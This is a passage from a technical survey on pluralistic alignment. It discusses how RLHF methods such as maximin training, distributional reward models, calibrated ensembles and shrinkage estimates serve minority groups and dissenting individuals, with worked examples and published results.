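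Designers usually choose the number of groups themselves, although *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* tries to learn it from the data. Kim and colleagues leave the choice to whoever deploys the robots, because every extra policy needs its own validation. American rules for medical exoskeletons, for example, require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. The work of validation is a good reason to keep the number of groups small, but it is unrelated to how much users vary.

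### Protecting the worst-off group

Once a developer has a reward model for each group, they can train a separate language model for each or a single one for everybody. A single model needs a rule for trading the groups off against each other. Chakraborty and colleagues use the maximin rule:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

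At each step, training finds the group $u$ with the lowest average reward under the current model and updates the model to raise that group's reward. When another group's average becomes the lowest, training switches to that group.

They tested the rule on three pairs of opposed groups. The win rates below are the percentage of answers that GPT-4, judging by each group's standards, preferred to the original model's answers. In the last column, the second group in each pair is the minority.

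| What the group wants | Maximin | Single reward, even mix | Single reward, 10:1 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a primary school pupil could follow | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Answers only a PhD student could follow | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise answers | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Very informative answers | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly, funny answers | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly answers | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

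Maximin beat the single reward for all six groups, even when both were trained on evenly split groups. The margins are small for a test with 50 prompts, where each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, though all six favor maximin. Maximin's lead over the single-reward models trained on a 10:1 split is larger, but that comparison is less fair because the training data differed as well as the rule.

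None of this tests what happens to dissenting members, because GPT-4 again played the users and every group was uniform inside.

Chakraborty and colleagues introduce the rule as one that maximises the minimum utility of all individuals, but their formula takes the minimum over groups. The two can conflict. Suppose group 1 has 80 typical members and 20 dissenting ones, group 2 has 100 members who all agree, and a developer must choose between two policies that give people these levels of satisfaction out of 10:

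| | Typical members of group 1 | Dissenting members of group 1 | Average of group 1 | Everyone in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 7 |
| Policy Y | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 7 |

The lowest group average is 7 under X and 6.8 under Y, so maximin over groups selects X and leaves 20 people at 1. Maximin over individuals would select Y, where nobody falls below 6. If training continued from X under the group rule, it would focus on raising group 2, whose members are all at 7, because the dissenters belong to the group with the higher average.

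If the rule is applied to individuals with ten comparisons each, the user who appears worst off may just be the one with the noisiest record, and training would then fit that noise. Kim and colleagues evaluate their policies by the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users, which is a reasonable compromise. This average depends less on any one person than a strict minimum does, and it counts badly served people whichever group they are in.

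Maximin also requires the groups' rewards to be on a common scale, which the Bradley-Terry model does not provide. Adding 5 to every score in a group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged, because they depend only on differences, but it can change which group looks worst off. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out that if one group's rewards are lower than the others' for every response, that group largely determines the policy. They normalise the rewards and prove that the best maximin policy is then a weighted geometric mean of the policies that would suit each group alone:

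$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ add up to one. This kind of average favours compromises. Suppose one group's policy gives gentle feedback 80% of the time, mixed feedback 19% and blunt feedback 1%, and the other group's policy swaps the gentle and blunt figures. With equal weights, the blend gives mixed feedback 52% of the time and each of the others 24%. A dissenting member gains if the compromise between groups happens to suit them, but their preferences affect the blend only through their group's policy.

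### Helping small groups

Maximin depends on its estimate of what each group wants, and that estimate is poor for a group with little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' film review experiment with smaller minorities. The minority's results worsened as its share of the data fell, and it needed a share of about 20% to nearly match the majority.

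Their solution is to use everybody's data to learn what the groups have in common. Group $u$'s reward model has parameters $\theta_u = B w_u$. The matrix $B$ describes a small set of traits, such as brevity or correctness, and is the same for all groups. The vector $w_u$ contains the group's weights on those traits. A small group then only needs enough data to estimate a few weights, and the theoretical bound on its error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's own part of it.

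Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority wanted brevity and a positive tone. In mathematics, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority share of data | Reviews, maximin | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, maximin | Mathematics, shared traits |
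|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was very small. In mathematics, sharing them did slightly worse than plain maximin once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own.

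The method assumes that group membership is already known, and Mukherjee and colleagues explicitly set aside personalisation to individual users, so a member who disagrees with the group still gets its weights. But sharing traits reduces the amount of data each group needs, which makes smaller groups more practical. Giving every person their own weights would remove the need for groups.

In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) use 1,300 emotional support conversations in which people seeking help rated their supporter's messages from 1 to 5. They train language models to predict whether a rating will be high (4 or 5) or low. They define the majority as users who give high ratings more than 60% of the time, a group that accounts for 81.4% of the conversations. They then use expectation-maximization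 (EM) to divide users into two groups and fit a model to each, placing each user with the model that assigns higher probability to the user's dialogues.

Sorting users this way made predictions much better for the minority. In the version with the best overall result, the minority's score rose from 0.37 to 0.70 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. But the gains were mostly in predicting the ratings that are typical of each group. For atypical ratings, F1 changed as follows:

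| Version of the model | Low ratings by majority users | High ratings by minority users |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.16 to 0.19 | 0.47 to 0.55 |
| Prompt that asks for reasoning about the user | 0.21 to 0.00 | 0.49 to 0.18 |
| Same prompt, also trained on written reasoning | 0.21 to 0.08 | 0.53 to 0.46 |

In two of the three versions, the system became worse at recognising when people departed from their group's usual pattern. This is only indirect evidence about dissenting members, since a low rating from a normally satisfied user may reflect one bad message rather than a stable preference. But we would expect this result if the models were learning to predict the typical member.

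Fu and colleagues then train a single model by reinforcement learning with two reference models, one for each group. The usual KL penalty has a single reference model, which may reflect the majority. Their penalty uses whichever group's model fits the current input better. This stops the penalty from pulling predictions for minority users towards the majority, but it can still pull predictions for dissenting members towards their own group's usual pattern. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the change improved predictions in two versions and made them slightly worse in the third. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping method fails for some subgroups within the minority. In the basic version, weighted F1 was 0 for one subgroup of four users and 1 for another of five.

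### Giving less weight to unusual choices

The methods so far take a group's recorded choices at face value. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train reward models for seven countries and give less weight to choices that depart strongly from a global reward model, one trained on broad preference data. If a participant chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, the comparison gets the weight

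$$W = \min\Big(e^{\,(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^+) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^-))/\beta},\; 1\Big)$$

where $r_{\text{glo}}$ is the global model's score and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weight falls (it is not the KL penalty weight). A choice that the global model agrees with gets full weight. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 0.37 if the global model prefers the rejected response by one point and 0.05 if it prefers it by three. A separate, optional filter removes many of the choices that the global model already predicts, so that training concentrates on what is distinctive about each country.

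The argument for the weighting is partly statistical. Suppose that 3% of all recorded choices are slips. If 30% of people in a country really hold a contrary view, then 93% of the contrary choices are sincere. If only 1% hold it, 25% are sincere. A single contrary choice is therefore weaker evidence of a sincere view when the true split is more lopsided, and strong disagreement with a global model may be a sign of a lopsided split. Oh and colleagues also want to avoid reinforcing harmful or extreme responses that happen to appear in a country's data.

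The results on PRISM moderately support the method. With the smaller of two base models, ordinary training on a country's choices predicted 62.1% of held-out choices on average. Weighting alone reached 61.1%, and tuned weighting with the filter reached 63.4%. Giving extra weight to strong disagreements reduced accuracy to 56.6%, which suggests that those choices are a poor guide to what people in the country generally choose. With the larger base model, weighting alone made almost no difference, at 63.0% against 62.9%.

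But better overall accuracy does not show that the discounted choices were noise. A reward model that gives each response one score for a whole country will predict more choices correctly if it ignores a small minority, whether that minority is careless or sincere. On the held-out choices that contradicted the smaller global model, accuracy fell from 27.4% with ordinary training to 18.2% with weighting alone. Oh and colleagues do not count this fall as a failure, because they regard very high accuracy on these choices as a possible sign of bias, but it is a failure for people who made those choices sincerely.

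The weighting also treats dissenting members unequally. A person who disagrees with most of their country keeps full weight if they agree with the global model, unless the filter removes the choice as uninformative. If they disagree with the global model too, they keep very little. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that grouping people by country can obscure internal minorities, and this weighting would discount some of those minorities the most.

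The weighting is a poorly targeted safeguard against harmful responses. It depends only on how strongly a choice disagrees with the global model, so a preference for very blunt feedback and a preference for hateful jokes could get the same weight. A developer who wants to exclude hateful content can screen for it directly, without discounting rare but harmless tastes.

The statistical argument is stronger, but it justifies discounting an unusual choice only the first time a person makes it. Saravanan and colleagues propose testing for stable disagreement by asking the same person the same question again, and that test applies here too. In the example where 1% of people hold the contrary view, one contrary choice has a 25% chance of being sincere. If the same person makes it again and slips are independent, the chance rises to 91%. A system could therefore start with the same discount and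 remove it when the person repeats the choice.

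## Recording the spread of opinion

A pooled reward model gives each response one score for everybody, and a mixture model gives it one score per group. A distributional preference model gives it a spread of scores across people. A response that most people love but a fifth hate therefore looks different from one that everybody finds fairly good, even if their averages are equal. This method needs no groups and no record of who made which choice. But it shows only that some users dissent, so the system still has to choose an answer for a person without knowing their view.

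### A distribution for every response

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed two versions of this idea, which they call distributional preference learning. In the mean-and-variance version, people's scores for each response $y$ are treated as normally distributed, and a neural network outputs the mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(y)$. In the categorical version, the network outputs a probability for each of $n$ evenly spaced scores $u_1 < \dots < u_n$, so the spread can take any shape, including two camps with nobody between them.

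Both versions predict a choice by drawing one score for each response at random and picking the higher. Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If an annotator preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the mean-and-variance loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y^+) - \mu(y^-)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y^+)^2 + \sigma(y^-)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. A wide spread shrinks the fraction and pulls the prediction towards 50%. The categorical loss adds up the same probability over all pairs of scores:

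$$-\log \sum_{i,j} p(u_i \mid y^+)\, p(u_j \mid y^-)\, c_{ij}$$

with $c_{ij}$ equal to 1 if $u_i > u_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

Votes on a single pair of responses do not determine the mean and the spread separately. An 80–20 vote fixes the fraction in the first loss at 0.84, which could come from a small gap in means with a narrow spread or a large gap with a wide one. The model has to learn to tell these cases apart by how each response fares against others. More data does not make the spread vanish, because the spread represents differences that the model's input leaves out.

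Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the spread across a whole dataset with a version of $r^2$, the statistic that measures how much of the variation a regression explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}$$

The numerator is the variation between responses' average scores, and the denominator is that plus the average variation in scores for the same response. If everybody agreed about every response, $r^2$ would be 1. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. The model received the responses but not which instruction the annotator had followed.

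| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of $r^2$ showed the conflict between the two instructions. They gave very different values for the same data, so $r^2$ is useful for comparing datasets under one version but not as an absolute measure of agreement.

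$r^2$ detects dissenting members poorly, partly because Siththaranjan and colleagues include inconsistent choices in hidden context, so the unexplained part mixes stable disagreement with noise. It also averages over all responses. Suppose average scores have a variance of 1 and people agree about every response except one in fifty, which a fifth of them score five points away from the rest. The scores for each such response have a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 25 = 4$, but $r^2$ only falls from 1 to $1/(1 + 4/50)$, or 0.93. A designer looking for narrow dissent should instead check the variance of scores for each response, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend for choosing what to inspect by hand.

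### Who disagrees with what

The model draws the two scores independently, and this loses the most useful information about a dissenter. Suppose the 80 users who want gentle feedback score it 1 and blunt feedback 0, while the other 20 do the reverse. A categorical model with the correct spread for each response has gentle at 1 with probability 0.8 and blunt at 1 with probability 0.2. It predicts that gentle wins $0.64 + 0.32/2 = 80\%$ of comparisons, exactly as in the data. But it implies a population quite unlike the real one:

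| | Real users | Users implied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Like gentle, dislike blunt | 80% | 64% |
| Dislike gentle, like blunt | 20% | 4% |
| Like both | 0% | 16% |
| Dislike both | 0% | 16% |

If a user of this system dislikes gentle feedback, the model predicts a 20% chance that they like blunt feedback, when the true chance is 100%. Training cannot correct this, because the predictions already match the votes. The mean-and-variance version has the same problem, because the variance of a difference between two scores should include a covariance term, and its loss omits it.

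### Ensembles that match the vote

Storing several complete reward functions, instead of a separate spread for each response, keeps likes and dislikes together. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a criterion for such an ensemble. If function $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, the weighted share of functions that score $y_1$ above $y_2$ is

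$$\hat p(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The ensemble is perfectly pairwise calibrated if this share always equals the share of people who prefer $y_1$. It is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between the two shares averages at most $\varepsilon$ over prompts and pairs of responses. In the feedback example, two functions are enough: one that favours gentle feedback, with weight 0.8, and one that favours blunt, with weight 0.2.

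Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. Halpern and colleagues prove that about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions are enough for an approximate one with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. They pick $k$ people at random and give their reward functions equal weights. If a share $p$ of the population prefers $y_1$, the share in the sample has variance $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 functions, the average squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

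The average error can be this small even when the ensemble leaves out a dissenting view entirely. Leaving out the 20 dissenters produces an error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$ on comparisons about bluntness. If one comparison in fifty is about bluntness, the omission adds only 0.0008 to the average, and the ensemble would meet a target of 0.01 without containing a single function that favours blunt feedback.

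The theorem on small ensembles includes outliers, because its proof draws people with extreme views as often as they occur. A separate theorem covers removing them. It uses a disagreement score, the probability that a reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a randomly chosen pair. A function is an outlier if its score exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest possible score plus $(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where the designer chooses $\beta \ge 2$. Removing all outliers leaves an ensemble whose average squared error is at most $\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{1}{\beta-1}\big)^2$.

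Whether this would remove dissenting members depends on how many matters they dissent on. Suppose the comparisons cover ten matters equally and people split 80 to 20 on each. A function that always sides with the majority disagrees with a random person 20% of the time, the lowest possible score. Each matter on which a function dissents adds 6 points. With $\beta = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the cut-off is 64%, so only functions that dissent on eight or more matters are outliers. Someone who dissents on one or two would not be removed, but neither would a function that is ordinary except that it rewards dangerous advice on one rare topic. This makes the score a weak safeguard against harmful preferences.

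The guarantee is also loose. In this example it limits the error after removal to 0.26, while a system that always predicted a 50–50 split would have an error of at most 0.25. Raising $\beta$ to 4 improves the limit to 0.12, but the cut-off rises to 85% and no function is extreme enough to remove. The theorem is informative mainly for populations that agree about most things.

No ensemble can solve a further problem with anonymous votes. When people vote on one matter at a time, the votes cannot show whether the 20% who want blunt feedback are the same people as the 20% who want no humour, as with the indistinguishable populations that Li and colleagues describe. An ensemble can be calibrated to the votes whether it assigns both preferences to one function or to separate functions. Halpern and colleagues accept that the true mixture of people cannot be recovered and aim for any ensemble that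 fits the votes. They suggest that a system could serve a user by picking the function that best matches a stated preference. If that function also avoids humour, a dissenter who asks only for blunt feedback could get responses without humour too.

Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one function at a time. They train the first on the vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, readjusting the weights after each addition. On four datasets, two to four functions often matched held-out votes better than any single reward function could by assigning every vote to the response it scored higher. Gains tapered off at around six functions. The comparison favors the ensemble, because a pooled Bradley-Terry model can also express an 80–20 split if its scores are read as probabilities. The ensemble adds a set of separate, internally consistent points of view. Halpern and colleagues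 show that the trained functions rank responses differently, but they do not test whether any actual people hold those points of view.

### Answering when only the split is known

Suppose a system's records show that 80 of its 100 users want gentle feedback and 20 want blunt feedback, but not which users want which. If the system has to answer before it can ask, it could always give gentle feedback, choose gentle feedback at random 80% of the time and blunt feedback 20% of the time, choose either with equal probability, or give one answer that covers both.

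| Rule | Suits each of the 80 | Suits each of the 20 | Suits users overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 100% of the time | Never | 80% |
| Gentle 80%, blunt 20% | 80% of the time | 20% of the time | 68% |
| Gentle 50%, blunt 50% | 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 50% |
| Both in one answer | Partly, every time | Partly, every time | Depends on the answer |

If the system gives blunt feedback with probability $q$, it suits $0.8 - 0.6q$ of users on average, so any departure from the majority's answer lowers the total. Sampling can therefore be defended only on grounds of fairness. A perfect match under Xiao and colleagues' method would produce the proportional rule, which is an odd way to be fair to dissenters because it still gives them the wrong kind of feedback most of the time. Among these lotteries, the maximin rule would choose the even split, which gives each user the feedback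 they prefer only half the time.

Proportional sampling makes more sense when the system stands in for a population than when it serves a person. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. They recommend this for jobs such as piloting a survey or simulating a society, where a model that always gave the majority's answer would misrepresent the population. They also note two drawbacks. Someone must choose the population, and the model will express a common but harmful opinion as often as people hold it.

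Randomising responses does not guarantee that minorities will sometimes get the response they prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the survey by Halpern and colleagues, describes maximal lotteries, which choose the distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in majority comparisons. These lotteries mix responses when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When one response beats every other, the lottery always chooses it, so the 20 dissenters would get only gentle feedback.

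Covering both views in a single answer corresponds to what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. An Overton-pluralistic response includes every reasonable answer, meaning any answer that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or that many people would agree with. Such a response might assess the draft gently and then list its worst faults. If everybody finds this 75% as good as the feedback they wanted, it does better overall than proportional sampling and raises the value each dissenter gets from 20% to 75%. It does worse overall than always being gentle, which it would beat only if people found it more than 80% as good.

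Such an answer is more useful for some questions than others. An explanation of a disputed policy can set out two positions in a few more sentences, and a reader may value seeing the one they reject. Someone who asked for a dinner recipe has little use for a second recipe they don't want. Sorensen and colleagues note that this form of pluralism requires long answers and can create a false balance if the range of reasonable views is poorly defined.

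A system with a distributional preference model can also rank responses by a low quantile of their scores, which favors the response that is least bad for the people who like it least. Suppose users score the feedback they want at 10 and the opposite kind at 0, and everyone gives a mixed response 6. At the 10% quantile, gentle and blunt both score 0 and mixed scores 6, so mixed wins. At the 25% quantile, gentle scores 10 and wins. The rule protects dissenters only if their share is larger than the quantile. The independence assumption does no harm here, because the rule needs only the spread of scores for each response and doesn't have to infer what a particular dissenter wants.

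Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the 1% quantile on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one:

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of comparison | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
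| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Recording the spread of opinion helped a good deal, but only once the system used it. The system could then use the quantile to identify responses that were good by one standard and terrible by another. This is encouraging for people who find the usual answer terrible, although the experiment tested a conflict between two instructions rather than between two kinds of people.

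The normal distribution makes the rule overcautious when a few users gain a lot, because large gains increase the standard deviation and so lower the estimated worst outcomes. In the Pell Grant example, where 80 users lose 1 unit each and 20 gain 10, the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 4.4. A normal distribution therefore puts the 1% quantile at about −9, though nobody loses more than 1, and a response that a few people badly need would look dangerous. The categorical version can avoid this because it can represent the two groups separately.

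### Whether broad answers reach everyone

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many views a single answer covers. The researchers recruited 1,208 people, matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each person three of 60 contested questions. For each question, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight language models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers clustered people by their votes and counted an answer as covering a cluster's view if the cluster's members gave that answer an average rating of at least 4.

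On average, the models covered 39% of the viewpoints on a question. The best possible combination of all eight models' answers would have covered 69%. When the researchers weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who held it, the average rose to 48%. An answer that satisfied only the largest cluster would score 52% on that measure, higher than seven of the eight models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result suggests that a balanced-sounding answer may not serve both the majority and the minority.

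The weighted score is a poor measure of whether an answer covers dissenting views. On gun control, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints. An answer that reflected two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would get 0.33 on the unweighted score and 0.66 on the weighted one. The unweighted score can also hide dissent, because it averages ratings within clusters. If 80 members of a cluster rate an answer 5 and 20 rate it 1, the average is 4.2 and the view counts as covered. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), a newer evaluation, avoids fixed categories by comparing models' output with individual people's responses.

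An answer can also include a person's view among several without representing that person. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge model, asked to estimate whether a whole answer would represent a particular user, often favoured an answer that took that user's side over one that set out several positions. The researchers changed the instruction to reward any answer that included the user's view. This change suits a benchmark of coverage, but a dissenter who wants help rather than a survey of opinion would ask something closer to the original question.

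Current training seems to push models towards broad answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that alignment makes answers vary less between samples, but each answer is longer and covers material that the original model would have spread over several. However, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer viewpoints once the user's own belief is revealed. That may be an improvement for a dissenter who wants their own preference followed, but one who wants to understand a disagreement loses the range of views that a broad answer is meant to provide.

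### How well models know the split

Every rule for dividing answers between two camps needs an estimate of their sizes. For most questions nobody has polled the users, so a system would have to rely on the language model's own estimate. Researchers test these estimates against surveys, usually with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If the true split is 80–20 and the model's estimate is 60–40, the distance is 0.2.

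*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models' estimates with human answers from 20 datasets. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than assuming that all options are equally popular. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and most scored below 20. If people split 80–20 on a question, a model that estimated 62–38 would score about 40. On questions chosen because groups differed on them, all five leading models tested made worse estimates when asked for the views of a specific group. Scores fell by about 10 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5 for political groups and 1 for men or women.

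They also found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved estimates by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were most divided. Tuning went from helping to hurting at a normalised entropy (a measure of spread from 0 to 1) of about 0.8. An 80–20 split between two options has an entropy of 0.72, so tuning should still help a little there and hurt on questions closer to an even split.

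A model can describe how opinion is split within a group fairly accurately and still not reproduce that split in its answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 for a group's opinions in percentages and also recorded the probabilities it gave to each answer when asked to reply as a member of the group. On average, the stated percentages differed from the survey results by 0.23. The answer probabilities differed by 0.55, which is worse than the 0.36 from treating all options as equally likely.

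The gap persists in newer models. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the same three sets of opinion questions and found an average distance of 0.29 for stated percentages. On 37% of questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, three open models' most likely reply differed from the answer to which they had given the highest percentage. The stated percentages were slightly more spread out than real opinion, while the reply probabilities were far more concentrated. A chatbot could therefore report that a fifth of users want blunt feedback, or even overstate their number, and still give everyone gentle feedback.

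Liu, Kaneko and Chu narrow the gap by taking a weighted average of the two distributions. The average's top answer matches the model's actual reply 96% of the time, up from 72% for the stated percentages, but the distance from human opinion rises from 0.29 to 0.34. The average therefore describes the model better, which matters for evaluation, but it doesn't help someone who disagrees with their group, because the model's replies don't change.

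A good score can also hide errors about minorities. If opinion is split 80–20, estimates of 100–0 and 60–40 are both off by 0.2, though the first leaves out the minority and the second doubles it. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models' estimates of expert opinion looked close to the real answers on one common measure but did poorly on a chi-square test, because the models gave rare options too much probability. A model that spreads its estimate evenly across the options also scores well wherever opinion is evenly spread. In the study by Liu and colleagues, one model that wasn't told which country to imitate matched Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions, apparently because Mongolian answers were spread almost evenly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking separately how many uncommon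 but genuine views a model's answer includes, which would directly expose the 100–0 error.

Training a model on survey data can bring its replies closer to the real split of opinion. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the answer shares for American opinion questions. The average Wasserstein distance from the true shares was 0.13 on questions left out of training, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the dataset. This distance measures how far probability must move along the answer scale. Flattening all of the original model's answers by the same amount achieved 0.17. How well the training carried over to other topics depended on how closely related the topics were. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* unintentionally reduced the model's creative ability.

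*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) reports fewer such drawbacks from training on a much wider range of tasks. Its method, Spectrum Tuning, uses more than 40 datasets in which the model must infer from examples what kind of answers to produce and how varied to make them. This improved both the model's ability to follow instructions and its ability to match varied distributions, whereas ordinary instruction tuning had traded one for the other. Because the examples can come from one person as well as from a population, the training also helped a system predict individual judgments.

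## Estimating the individual, starting from the group

If a fifth of a group wants blunt feedback, a system still can't tell whether the next user does. The usual way to estimate one person's preference from a short record is shrinkage, which starts from the group's average and moves towards the person's own choices as they accumulate. If a member who disagrees with the group keeps making choices, the estimate will eventually be right for them. How soon depends largely on how much the system assumes preferences vary within the group.

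### How much weight a short record should get

Suppose a person's true preference on some matter is $\theta$, and the system has $n$ observations of it, each equal to $\theta$ plus random noise with variance $s$. The group's average is $m$, and members' true preferences vary around it with variance $t$, the within-group variance. The estimate is a weighted average of the person's mean observation $\bar x$ and the group's average:

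$$\hat\theta = w\,\bar x + (1-w)\,m$$

A large $w$ lets in noise from the person's record, which adds $w^2 s/n$ to the expected squared error. A small $w$ ignores the difference between the person and the group, which adds $(1-w)^2 t$ on average across members. The sum is smallest where $w\,s/n = (1-w)\,t$, which gives

$$w = \frac{nt}{nt+s}$$

With no observations, the estimate for a person is the group's average. The person's own record gets half the weight when the number of observations, $n$, equals $s/t$, and nearly all of it when $n$ is much larger.

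Suppose a group's average is +1, on a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for gentle feedback, and a dissenter's true preference is −1. The expected estimate is $1 - 2w$, which becomes negative once $w$ exceeds a half. With $s = 4$, this happens at the fifth observation if $t = 1$, and at the seventeenth if the system assumes that $t = 0.25$. The table also gives the chance that the estimate is negative, like the dissenter's true preference, if the noise is normally distributed.

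| Observations | Expected estimate, $t = 1$ | Chance it is negative | Expected estimate, $t = 0.25$ | Chance it is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 7% | 0.88 | 0% |
| 5 | −0.11 | 59% | 0.52 | 1% |
| 17 | −0.62 | 94% | −0.03 | 55% |

A system that underestimates the variety inside a group is therefore slow to respond to dissenters, even when their choices are just as clear.

The formula minimises error averaged over all members, so it can make the estimate for a particular member worse. For a person at distance $d$ from the group's average, the shrunken estimate is more accurate than the average of their own observations only if $d^2 < 2t + s/n$. With $t = 1$ and $s = 4$, the two are equally accurate for the dissenter in the example after two observations. From the third onwards, the dissenter's own average is more accurate. But the system cannot stop shrinking only for such people,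 because three noisy observations are not enough to identify them.

A system that uses one value of $t$ for every matter can easily underestimate it. In the earlier feedback example, scoring gentle as +1 and blunt as −1 gives an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64. With $s = 4$, a blunt member's expected estimate turns negative at the fourth observation. If the group agrees completely on 49 other matters and the system averages the variance over all fifty, $t$ falls to 0.0128 and the expected estimate doesn't turn negative until the 188th observation. Estimating $t$ separately for each matter avoids this, but it requires repeated answers from the same people, as Saravanan and colleagues showed.

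Marketing researchers commonly estimate shoppers' tastes with hierarchical Bayesian models, which treat each person's preferences as a draw from a population distribution and so shrink individual estimates toward the group average. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared this approach with a neural network pretrained on synthetic prediction tasks. The data were shoppers' repeated choices between yoghurt brands. The network predicted purchases better, and its lead was largest for shoppers with 10 to 40 recorded purchases. Liu and Zhang say that shrinkage most distorts estimates for atypical consumers in this range. That is plausible, because with fewer purchases there is too little data about the person for any method to use, and with many more the person's own record outweighs the group's influence. The median PRISM user, with 22 comparisons,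 would fall inside that range.

### Learning a description of each user

Describing a person's preferences about text takes more than one number. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, apply much the same idea to a learned description of each user, which is a short list of numbers $z$. Many later papers on personal reward models build on their method, variational preference learning (VPL), or compare against it.

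VPL trains two networks together. An encoder takes a few of user $u$'s comparisons, $C_u$, and outputs a normal distribution $q(z \mid C_u)$ over possible descriptions. A reward model then scores responses for a given $z$. Training maximises

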